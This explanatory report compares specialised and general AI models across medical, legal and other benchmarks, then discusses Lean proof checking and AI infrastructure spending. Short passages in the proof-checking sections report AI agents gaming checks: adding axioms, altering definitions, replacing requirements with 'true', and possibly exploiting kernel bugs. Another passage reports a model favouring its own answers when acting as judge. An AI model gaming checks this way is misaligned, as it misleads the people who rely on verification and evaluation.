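Developers can specialise a system by pretraining a model on text from one field, by training a general model further, or by connecting an unchanged general model to a library of specialist documents. Readers can rarely tell from a product's name which method its developer used, so many comparisons are hard to interpret.

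### BloombergGPT

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters. Bloomberg pretrained it on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text, and much of the financial text came from the company's own archives. In Bloomberg's tests, it beat open general models of similar or larger size on financial tasks.

Better models than those were available. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared Bloomberg's published scores with GPT-4's in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On ConvFinQA, a test that asks a series of questions requiring calculations from a company's financial report, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT was better than GPT-4 at identifying the names of people, places and organisations in loan agreements, but a much simpler statistical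 model trained only for that task beat both.

Bloomberg's archives probably gave its model little advantage on ConvFinQA because each question comes with the passage needed to answer it. The test measures careful reading and arithmetic, and GPT-4 was better at both.

### Medical exams

Medicine had a similar contest in 2023. Google had given its general model PaLM 2 further medical training to make Med-PaLM 2, which scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, raised GPT-4's score above that without changing its parameters. They worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Their method, Medprompt, has three steps:

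1. A search finds the five practice questions most similar to the new one.
2. GPT-4 reads those questions with explanations that it wrote earlier. The researchers had thrown out any explanation that led to the wrong answer.
3. GPT-4 answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

| Test | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4 with five fixed examples | GPT-4 with Medprompt |
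|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 86.5% | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| Indian medical entrance exams | 72.3% | 72.4% | 79.1% |
| Questions about research abstracts | 81.8% | 75.2% | 82.0% |
| Anatomy | 84.4% | 80.0% | 89.6% |

With ordinary prompting, GPT-4 scored lower than Med-PaLM 2 on three of these four tests. The winning system combined a general model with a search component and a simple checker. It relied on a stock of medical questions with known answers but needed no medical experts. In a separate comparison on MedQA, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with its own explanations as examples and 83.8% with explanations written by clinicians.

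The next generation of general models needed even less help. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, often beat GPT-4 with Medprompt when given only the question. Adding worked examples to the prompt tended to lower its performance. This is a clear case of absorption, since the new model did without special prompting what engineers had built Medprompt to do.

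Comparing Med-PaLM 2 with GPT-4 can't show what medical training adds, because the two also differ in size, age and design. A fairer test compares a medical model with the general model it was built from. Several papers, including *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (discussed below), reported gains for medical models over general ones of the same size. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared seven medical language models with their general base models, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. When the prompts included three worked examples, the medical model did better in about 12% of comparisons and worse in 38%. In the rest, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

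The pattern also holds for clinical notes and other working documents. *BRIDGE* (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on such text, in nine languages, and found that most medical models did worse than comparable general ones. It attributes this partly to the older general models that the medical models were built on, and partly to training text drawn mainly from research articles instead of patient records.

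*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* likewise found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, though Google's MedGemma-27B often came second. It suggests that narrow training can make a model lose some of its general reasoning ability. It adds that the results don't show medical training is useless, because the leading general models were newer and larger.

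### Two studies of clinical tools, two winners

Doctors now mostly use finished products, which may combine a model with a search system and licensed journals. OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for clinicians, says about 40% of physicians use it. Two studies published in June 2026 compared it with leading general models and reached opposite conclusions.

The first began as a December 2025 preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), and later appeared in Nature Medicine. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the final version and the dispute that followed. The researchers, based at the NYU Langone hospital system in New York, first used 500 questions from MedQA and HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, with three AI models as judges. The general models did better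 than the clinical tools, but a peer reviewer wrote that the design had "fundamental flaws" (*Peer Review File*, 2026). Reviewers also pointed out that the general models might have seen the answers in training. The researchers then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians and had other physicians grade the answers. The general models did better again.

The second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used only physician graders for its main results. The table compares it with the physician-graded part of the first study.

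| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Clinical tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| Questions | 100, from an organisation's ChatGPT service | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Physicians | 12, at one institution | 149, in 36 US states |
| Scoring | Each answer alone, on a four-point scale | Two answers side by side, on a five-point scale |
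| Winner | General models | OpenEvidence |

In both studies, the better-performing system was the kind doctors had originally sent the questions to. Feng and colleagues point out that clinicians may use the two kinds of tool for different purposes. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If many doctors do the same, each study's questions suited one kind of system more than the other.

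Feng and colleagues measured a "win difference", the percentage of comparisons in which physicians preferred a system minus the percentage in which they preferred its rival. These are the figures for factual accuracy:

| Comparisons counted | OpenEvidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | +24.7 | −1.5 | −2.1 | −21.1 |
| Only "much better" counts as a win | +9.6 | +2.8 | +0.2 | −12.6 |
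| Physicians without OpenEvidence accounts | +22.6 | −3.6 | −4.6 | −16.2 |
| Questions from HealthBench | +14.1 | −9.1 | −2.9 | −8.0 |

The best evidence that OpenEvidence's lead doesn't depend entirely on questions from its own platform is that it also led on HealthBench questions, which came from elsewhere. That lead was smaller, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 25 points. Physicians also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. When GPT-5.5's answer was longer, its win difference was about +2. OpenEvidence led whether its answers were longer or shorter.

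These figures measure physicians' preferences rather than error rates. A physician can prefer one answer to another when both are correct or both are wrong, and nobody checked the answers against a reference. Half the comparisons took 127 seconds or less, which left little time to look anything up. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians contacted completed the survey.

OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. The researchers had no affiliation with the company, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. OpenEvidence in turn accuses the NYU team of hiding a conflict of interest. It says the team had asked to use OpenEvidence's system in an in-house medical AI, and that the study appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, says the team disclosed its interests as the rules required.

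The second study also casts doubt on the first one's AI judges. When Feng and colleagues had the three general models repeat the physicians' comparisons, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Even the three judges' combined rankings barely correlated with the physicians'. But the AI judges generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best, so a bias towards general models can't easily explain why it lost in the first study.

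Exam scores won't settle the dispute either. OpenEvidence criticised the NYU team for using MedQA, but in September the company announced that its new Darwin model had scored 100% on the same test (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). Once a system scores 100%, the test can no longer show which system is better, and MedQA's questions have been public for years.

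Smaller studies by a tool's own developers deserve even more caution. In one such study, gastroenterologists gave GastroGPT, a model customised for their specialty, an average rating of 8.1 out of 10, compared with 7.0 for Claude and 5.2 for GPT-4. The test used ten simulated cases, and the general models are now several generations old.

No study has shown that either kind of system improves patients' health. The MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems does.

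### Legal research tools

Legal research should suit a specialised product, because lawyers need exact citations and publishers such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters own large, well-organised databases of cases. Both companies have sold AI tools that search these databases before answering, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reports the first preregistered test of AI legal research tools, for which the Stanford team published its plan before collecting results. The researchers wrote more than 200 legal queries and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with about 43% for GPT-4.

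The tools therefore did better than a general model but were far from free of hallucinations. GPT-4 had to answer from memory, so the comparison does not separate the effect of specialising from the effect of search. The tools' errors fit the pattern that Fan and colleagues found, described in the previous section. Retrieving a case from a database ensures that the case exists, but the model can still misread it or choose one that a later court has overruled.

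A later comparison let the general model search the web too. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a legal research report that compared three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and with lawyers. ChatGPT scored about 80% on accuracy, roughly level with the specialised products, while the lawyers scored about 70%. The specialised products scored about six points higher than ChatGPT on citing authoritative sources. Their makers had volunteered for the test, and the two largest publishers were not among them, so the result may not apply to the whole market.

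When the general models could also search, the legal tools' advantage lay mainly in their sources. Source quality was also OpenEvidence's strongest category in the study by Feng and colleagues, with a win difference of +38.8. Lawyers and doctors have good reason to value proper sources, which make answers easier to check.

### Patient records, scans and storms

Specialised models have a clearer lead where the public web contains little of the relevant data. In November 2025, a month before the NYU preprint on clinical tools, an overlapping group, again including Oermann, published a paper with nearly the opposite title, *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They pretrained a family of small models called Lang1 on web text and 80 billion tokens of clinical text, including patient notes.

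The researchers tested Lang1 on predictions that hospitals need for planning, such as whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days and whether an insurer will refuse a claim. Without training on these tasks, both general and specialised models did badly on most of them. After training on past cases with known outcomes, a Lang1 model with 1 billion parameters beat general models up to 70 times larger given the same training.

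The two papers are compatible. Medical textbooks and journals are widely available, so a large general model has probably learned much of what an exam tests. A hospital's notes are private and full of local abbreviations and habits that no textbook explains. Its patients' outcomes are private too, and without them a model can't learn which details in a note predict readmission there.

*An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* describes MedGemma, which Google made by training its open Gemma 3 models further on medical images and text. Larger general models often did better overall, but MedGemma beat much larger ones on tasks involving images. On general tests, it scored only slightly below ordinary Gemma 3 models of the same size. These results come from MedGemma's own developers, though its good results in the HIV study were independent.

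Google DeepMind's specialised hurricane model doesn't use text. It learned from reconstructions of past global weather and records of thousands of observed storms. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports that it predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in the 2026 season up to September 6. Its path errors were up to 30% smaller at five days, and it was about as accurate as the official forecasts on storm strength.

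The model was compared with human forecasters and their tools, not with a language model, but the result shows how much a narrow model can achieve with the right data and an outside test. Each storm's actual path is eventually known, so developers can score decades of forecasts exactly. A chatbot asked about next week's hurricane would do best to look up this model's forecast, which makes the model a component in the sense used here.

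### Narrow tasks in large volumes

Some jobs require the same small judgement millions of times, such as finding every disease named in a collection of research abstracts. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) gives results for this task using an F1 score, which combines the share of a system's labels that are right (precision, P) with the share of the names that it finds (recall, R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

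GPT-4 scored 71.3 out of 100, compared with 90.0 for the best specialised system. Similarly, *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that models with only 345 million parameters extracted information from clinical notes better than much larger general models. The smaller models were pretrained on clinical notes and then tuned for the task, while the general models learned it from examples in the prompt. The smaller models did better even when few labelled examples were available for tuning.

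General models have improved greatly since then, and some would probably now match these scores. The small models' cost advantage may last longer. The MedGemma paper found a 500-fold difference in computing cost between the smallest MedGemma, with 4 billion parameters, and the most expensive general model it tested.

A small model still has to earn back the cost of making it. If labelling examples and tuning the model cost F, and each answer costs c_L from the large model and c_S from the small one, the small model is cheaper overall once the number of answers n satisfies:

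n > F / (c_L − c_S)

Suppose F is $20,000, the large model costs one cent per note, and the small one costs 1/500 as much. The hospital breaks even after about 2 million notes. If competition cuts the large model's price by 90%, the break-even point rises to about 20 million. A small tuned model therefore suits a national insurer better than a single clinic, provided it makes no more errors than the large model on the insurer's own documents.

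The insurer can find that out by having staff label a few hundred notes and count each system's mistakes.

### What the specialist has that the general model lacks

The results depend less on whether a system is specialised than on whether it has data, tools or tests that the other system lacks. Further training on medical articles adds little when the base model was already trained on most of them, but training on private records with known outcomes can add a great deal. So can a tool, such as a database that tracks which court decisions remain in force, or an automatic check on answers, such as the one Lean provides for training specialised theorem-proving models.

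An advantage of this kind lasts only while the general model lacks whatever produced it. Clever prompting gave Medprompt a lead of about a year. Hospital records are harder to copy, but a hospital could also use them to train a general model, as Jiang and colleagues did for their comparison. Lang1 outperformed the general model with far fewer parameters, so it seems to have benefited from learning clinical language early in training as well as from the outcomes.

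Buyers should also compare general models with one another. In the original AA-Omniscience results, Jackson and colleagues found that the leading models in the six broad fields came from three companies, and they advise choosing a model according to its intended use rather than its overall score. A law firm might gain as much by switching to another general model as by buying a legal one.

The hardest question is what "specialised" means for a commercial product. Many of the chatbots that hospitals now offer their doctors are general models inside a product that meets privacy rules. The legal tools tested by Magesh and Surani attach a language model to a publisher's documents. If such a product beats ChatGPT, the cause may be the documents, the search system, the model's instructions on how to write for professionals, or extra training. Feng and colleagues let the general models search the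 web but gave them little clinical prompting, and conclude only that "targeted engineering and customization" can help.

To separate these causes, researchers could give a general model and a specialised one the same library, search system and instructions, then test both again with the public web in place of the library. If the general model matched OpenEvidence when both used OpenEvidence's library, a company that wanted more reliable medical answers should spend on licensing journals and improving search rather than on training its own model.

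## Formal proof checking in mathematics and software

Developers of theorem-proving models can use a program to check every answer automatically, while makers of medical and legal systems have no such program. One of these checkers is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft in 2013 to prove code correct, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science. General models now also write Lean proofs. Mathematics is therefore the best place to see what a strong general model can do with a checker that almost never accepts a wrong answer.

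### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. This short theorem is a variant of an example in the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*:

```
theorem swap (a b : Prop) : a ∧ b → b ∧ a :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement that for any propositions a and b, if "a and b" is true, then "b and a" is true. The second line is the proof. In Lean, every proof has a type, just as a number in an ordinary program may have the type "integer". The type of a proof is the proposition it proves.

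Lean's front end expands the second line into a complete formal term and passes it to the kernel, a small program that has the final say on every proof. The kernel then works like this:

1. It supposes that someone has supplied h, a proof of a ∧ b. The left part of h is a proof of a, and the right part is a proof of b.
2. It works out the type of the pair ⟨h.right, h.left⟩. A proof of b followed by a proof of a has the type b ∧ a.
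3. The whole line therefore turns any proof of a ∧ b into a proof of b ∧ a, so its type is a ∧ b → b ∧ a.
4. The kernel compares this type with the statement. They match, so it accepts the theorem.

If the second line ended in ⟨h.left, h.right⟩ instead, the pair would have the type a ∧ b and Lean would reject the proof.

The user could also replace the second line with a command called "grind", which searches for a proof automatically. The search program is complicated and may contain mistakes, but the kernel checks any term it produces. It checks terms from a professor or a language model in the same way, so nobody has to trust the author of a proof.

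Long proofs build on earlier theorems. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) counts nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. He also reports that this work used to be slow, with the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, taking about 20 work-years.

### From specialised provers to general models

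Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was the first well-known AI system to produce such proofs at a high level. In 2024, together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains how DeepMind trained it. A language model based on Gemini translated about a million problems into Lean statements, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove large numbers of formal problems. A bad translation could still be useful practice, because Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement. People translated the contest problems by hand, because a bad translation there would have lost points.

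A year later, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad by solving five of the six problems. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so people had to read and mark them. Specialised provers had also improved. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle, a Lean-based system from the company Harmonic, reached gold level at the same olympiad. Two other Lean-based systems solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a hard contest for undergraduates. General models could evidently find proofs at this level without a formal checker, but Lean let people know that a proof was right without reading it.

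In 2026, general models began writing formal proofs. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 access to Coq, an older proof checker, and let it choose its own approach. It proved all 318 lemmas they set from one library, whereas earlier provers built on language models had managed about one in eight. The general model did the work of the specialised prover but still needed the checker, as ARIA had predicted.

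In September, dozens of Claude agents produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true, so the agents were formalising existing mathematics. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had a five-year grant to do the same job, compiled their code himself.

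### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. It limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published a four-page note and a large body of Lean code, but no paper setting out the proof.

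The code ran to about 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to read. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement issued the next day, certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

- **Statement:** Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- **Compilation:** Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
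- **Match:** Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same.
- **Validity:** Lean's official kernel and several independent ones accepted the proof. They checked an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent kernel, nanoda, also checked nearly 1.5 million declarations, the definitions and lemmas that the proof uses, and found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's checks of this version took five hours, and all six kernels accepted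 it.

Mathematicians had already supplied the statement, and Lean's developers had built the software to check a proof of it. Alpöge and Claude supplied the argument. Lean's kernel could not have found the proof, but without a kernel to check it, a correct proof would have been hard to distinguish from the incorrect ones that Maier notes appear every year. When correct proofs are that rare, even a checker that is right 95% of the time is of little use.

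Other old problems were solved in the same week. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, with Lean versions, that VP ≠ VNP. This is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and it implies that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent of a large matrix. OpenAI also released a Lean-verified disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path of edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

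### Checkers as a source of training data

A checker can also improve a general model during training, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Suppose the model tries to prove a theorem eight times, and each attempt earns 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. If Lean accepts two, the average reward is 0.25. The training algorithm then makes the two valid proofs more likely, because they scored 0.75 above the average, and the six failures less likely, because they scored 0.25 below it. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

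When a problem was very hard, AlphaProof generated many variants of it and trained on those before returning to the original. Some variants were likely to be easier, which gave the system successes to learn from.

Human ratings can't provide this kind of training at the same scale. A rater needs hours to check a long proof and may still miss a subtle gap, which rewards the model for a convincing mistake. Lean can check millions of attempts, and a proof with a gap earns no reward, however convincing it looks. Money spent on a better checker therefore also improves general models.

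Grading has to check more than whether a file compiles, because some agents add a convenient axiom or change a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial. In a test of verified software described below, the grader rejected the best agent's work as cheating on 14% of the requirements that the agent failed to meet. If training rewarded such tricks, the model would learn to use them more.

It is less clear how much this training helps with factual questions. Learning to find proofs may also teach a model to look for gaps in its reasoning, but it doesn't teach the model facts, such as when a town was founded. Amodei and Sutskever disagree about how widely skills from checkable tasks carry over to other tasks, and the proofs of 2026 don't settle the disagreement because proving theorems is itself a checkable task.

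### Tests and proofs for software

Programmers usually check code by running it on selected inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, so testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. A proof can cover every input that the specification allows.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tests miss. It used 500 real problems reported in open-source Python projects, each with a known fix and a set of tests hidden from the model. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote patches that passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the problems. A language-model auditor then tried to write further tests that the known fix passed and Claude's patch failed. After this audit, 58.2% of the problems still had a passing patch, so the auditor had found a difference in about 32% of the patches that passed the hidden tests. Some of those differences may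 concern behaviour that the original problem report didn't cover, so 32% is probably an upper estimate of the share of these patches that were wrong.

The researchers then gave the model different kinds of help:

| What the model had besides the problem report | Passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A proof checker and a formal specification it wrote itself | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
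| A proof checker and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

The ranges cover three proof checkers. A correct specification helped a great deal, only partly because it revealed which functions to change. English specifications worked at least as well as formal ones on the hidden tests, but formal ones did better under stricter checks. When the model had the formal specification, 93.6% to 95.0% of its solutions also passed formal verification, while only 80.0% of those based on the English one passed the auditor's check. These are different checks, so the comparison isn't exact. Also, the formal checkers verified a version of the code in their own language, and language models judged whether it matched the Python patch.

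A specification that the model wrote for itself brought no improvement. When Ma and colleagues tested specification writing separately, only 56% of the specifications passed their audit. Most of the rest correctly described some of the functions involved in the fix but left others unconstrained.

Models are much better at writing code to a specification that someone else supplies. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave off-the-shelf models thousands of formal specifications and asked for both a program and a proof. Some tasks used Lean, and others used Dafny or Verus, whose built-in solvers fill in many proof steps automatically. Later tests used other tasks, so the rows of this table do not form a single trend:

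| Date | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Write a program and proof in Lean | 27% |
| September 2025 | The same, in Verus | 44% |
| September 2025 | The same, in Dafny | 82% |
| June 2026 | Restore missing proof hints in Dafny programs | 92.7% |
| August 2026 | Write and prove whole software projects in Lean | 27 of 43 |

The June result comes from *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that repeatedly repairs a program in response to the errors the verifier reports. Bursuc and colleagues had reported that success on this kind of task rose from 68% to 96% in a year. But *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96% counts every task that at least one model solved. The best single model reached about 89%.

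The August test is the closest to ordinary software development. For *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) adapted 43 real projects in areas such as cryptography and distributed systems, and wrote 2,705 specifications for them. They count a project as solved only when every proof goes through, because a single unproved specification may hide a bug. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with 90 minutes per project, met 87.3% of the specifications but solved only 27 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 solved eight, partly because it was often still writing proofs when time ran out. Hard projects needed a library of shared lemmas, but the agents tended to work on each specification separately. Stronger models have appeared since, so the current figure is probably higher.

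### When the specification is wrong

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, which may not be what its users need. In a March lecture, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reported that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving had rewritten zlib, a compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. The theorem, which de Moura showed in a lecture that May, applies to any data smaller than one gibibyte and every compression level:

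decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

This is a strong guarantee that nobody will lose data. However, two programs that returned their input unchanged would satisfy the equation without compressing anything. The equation also doesn't require the compressed file to work with other software. The new version passed a test suite, which gives some evidence about behaviour the theorem doesn't cover. Breen and colleagues also found that passing a verifier and passing tests measure different aspects of a program.

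*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) distinguishes three things that people may mean by "verified" code: the verifier accepted the program, the program is formally tied to the intended specification, and the specification expresses what its author meant. A program can meet the first condition without meeting the other two. In an extreme case, an AI system replaces a demanding requirement with the single word "true", which every program satisfies. Bursuc and colleagues screened their translated specifications for this problem but still found a few with trivial solutions when they read a sample by hand.

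A model that writes the specification after seeing the code may also copy the code's bugs into it, and the verifier would then certify those bugs as intended behaviour. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a written requirement together with a faulty program. In one group of simple programs, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 17 specifications that followed the program's mistake and 12 that were too weak to catch it.

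Sometimes an existing program can serve as the specification. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) had agents search for a faster version of a program and a proof that it behaves the same as the original. Nobody has to describe the correct behaviour, but the new program will keep any bugs in the old one.

Mathematical statements are usually shorter and clearer, but they can go wrong too. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Buzzard gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem, where ℕ stands for the natural numbers:

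∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. A Lean version of the theorem that doesn't exclude zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody will be able to prove it. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

Buzzard found something similar in the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. Of the 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume that it did.

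Even an expert may have trouble checking a statement that rests on many new definitions. Axiom, an AI company, has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The meaning of the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to certify because its definitions were already in Mathlib.

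A checked theorem doesn't guarantee that the written explanation beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, took the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², then asked GPT-6 Astra to put that argument into Lean. The model produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², so Lean confirmed the statement even though the original argument was wrong.

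Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in serious research too. OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, contains an estimate that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean shows the paper's main theorem to be true, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the written proof still needs ordinary peer review. A chatbot's prose explanation also needs review, even when a checked result is attached to it.

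### Bugs in the kernel

Lean is a sound checker only if its kernel has no serious bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel had failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition. This gap made it possible to prove a contradiction, and therefore to prove anything. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a reduced version of the bug.

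An older version of nanoda also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because it copied that part of its design. Proof checkers with a common origin can therefore share mistakes, just as language models do. Later that summer, an OpenAI researcher used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, all of which nanoda caught.

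Lean's developers responded by using AI to help build better checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote under close human supervision. Claude also proved that con-leche can't accept a proof of a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Because con-leche's compiler might have bugs, the team made a second version, con-ron, in a different programming language. Both checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a false proof could have passed only if several separately written programs had compatible flaws.

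AI makes these bugs easier to find, and some people worry that an agent might exploit one instead of doing the proof it was asked for. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, hadn't seen an agent do this without explicit instructions, and in *Riemann con leche* (2026) he calls the worry theoretical so far.

### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Lean can establish that a theorem is true before anyone can explain why. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the Riemann proof with help from three AI systems. The draft of 22 November has 265 pages, but it reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. Readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those.

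This matters little to someone who only needs the result, but other mathematicians want to reuse the ideas, and someone has to understand a statement well enough to know whether it is the right one. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is optimistic about AI's role but warns that a badly planned rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

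The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have changed their rules for 2027 because AI makes it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but one of them has to explain the work in a video.

### Facts that have no formal specification

Lean cannot verify most of the claims that people ask chatbots about. A user could declare as an axiom that a certain town was founded in 1843, and Lean would then accept a proof that it is older than a town founded in 1900. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, which is how Rubinstein knew that the Riemann proof had no hidden assumptions. But it cannot check whether the founding year is right, which requires someone to look at the town's records.

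Formal checking can still handle part of some factual answers. If a chatbot says that a company's profit doubled, a program can verify the arithmetic from the two figures, and a person or a claim checker can compare those figures with the annual report. Ma and colleagues divided their software problems in a similar way. They proved the new code correct on the assumption that the existing functions it called behaved as described, then tested those descriptions on many inputs. The proof was only as reliable as those assumptions, just as the guarantees in Dalrymple and colleagues' designs are only as reliable as the world models they depend on.

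This division works best where a long calculation follows from a few easily confirmed facts, as in a tax return. A history question usually involves many facts to establish and almost no calculation, so a proof checker could check very little of the answer.

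## Investment and incentives

Lean is free to download and usually needs little computing power to check a finished proof. The general models that find the proofs are expensive, and spending on them and their data centres far exceeds what any maker of proof checkers has raised.

### How much money goes where

Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, cites Bloomberg's count of future spending. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had agreed by late October to spend about $1.3 trillion on future leases, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion on other orders.

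Other counts cover different companies, periods and kinds of spending. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) reports that four of the big companies have already spent about $1.1 trillion since 2023. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts 2026 capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX at up to $828 billion. Morgan Stanley found roughly $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments at seven companies, according to *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (Axios, 2026). Morgan Stanley's count includes some of the same companies as Bloomberg's, so the two shouldn't be added together.

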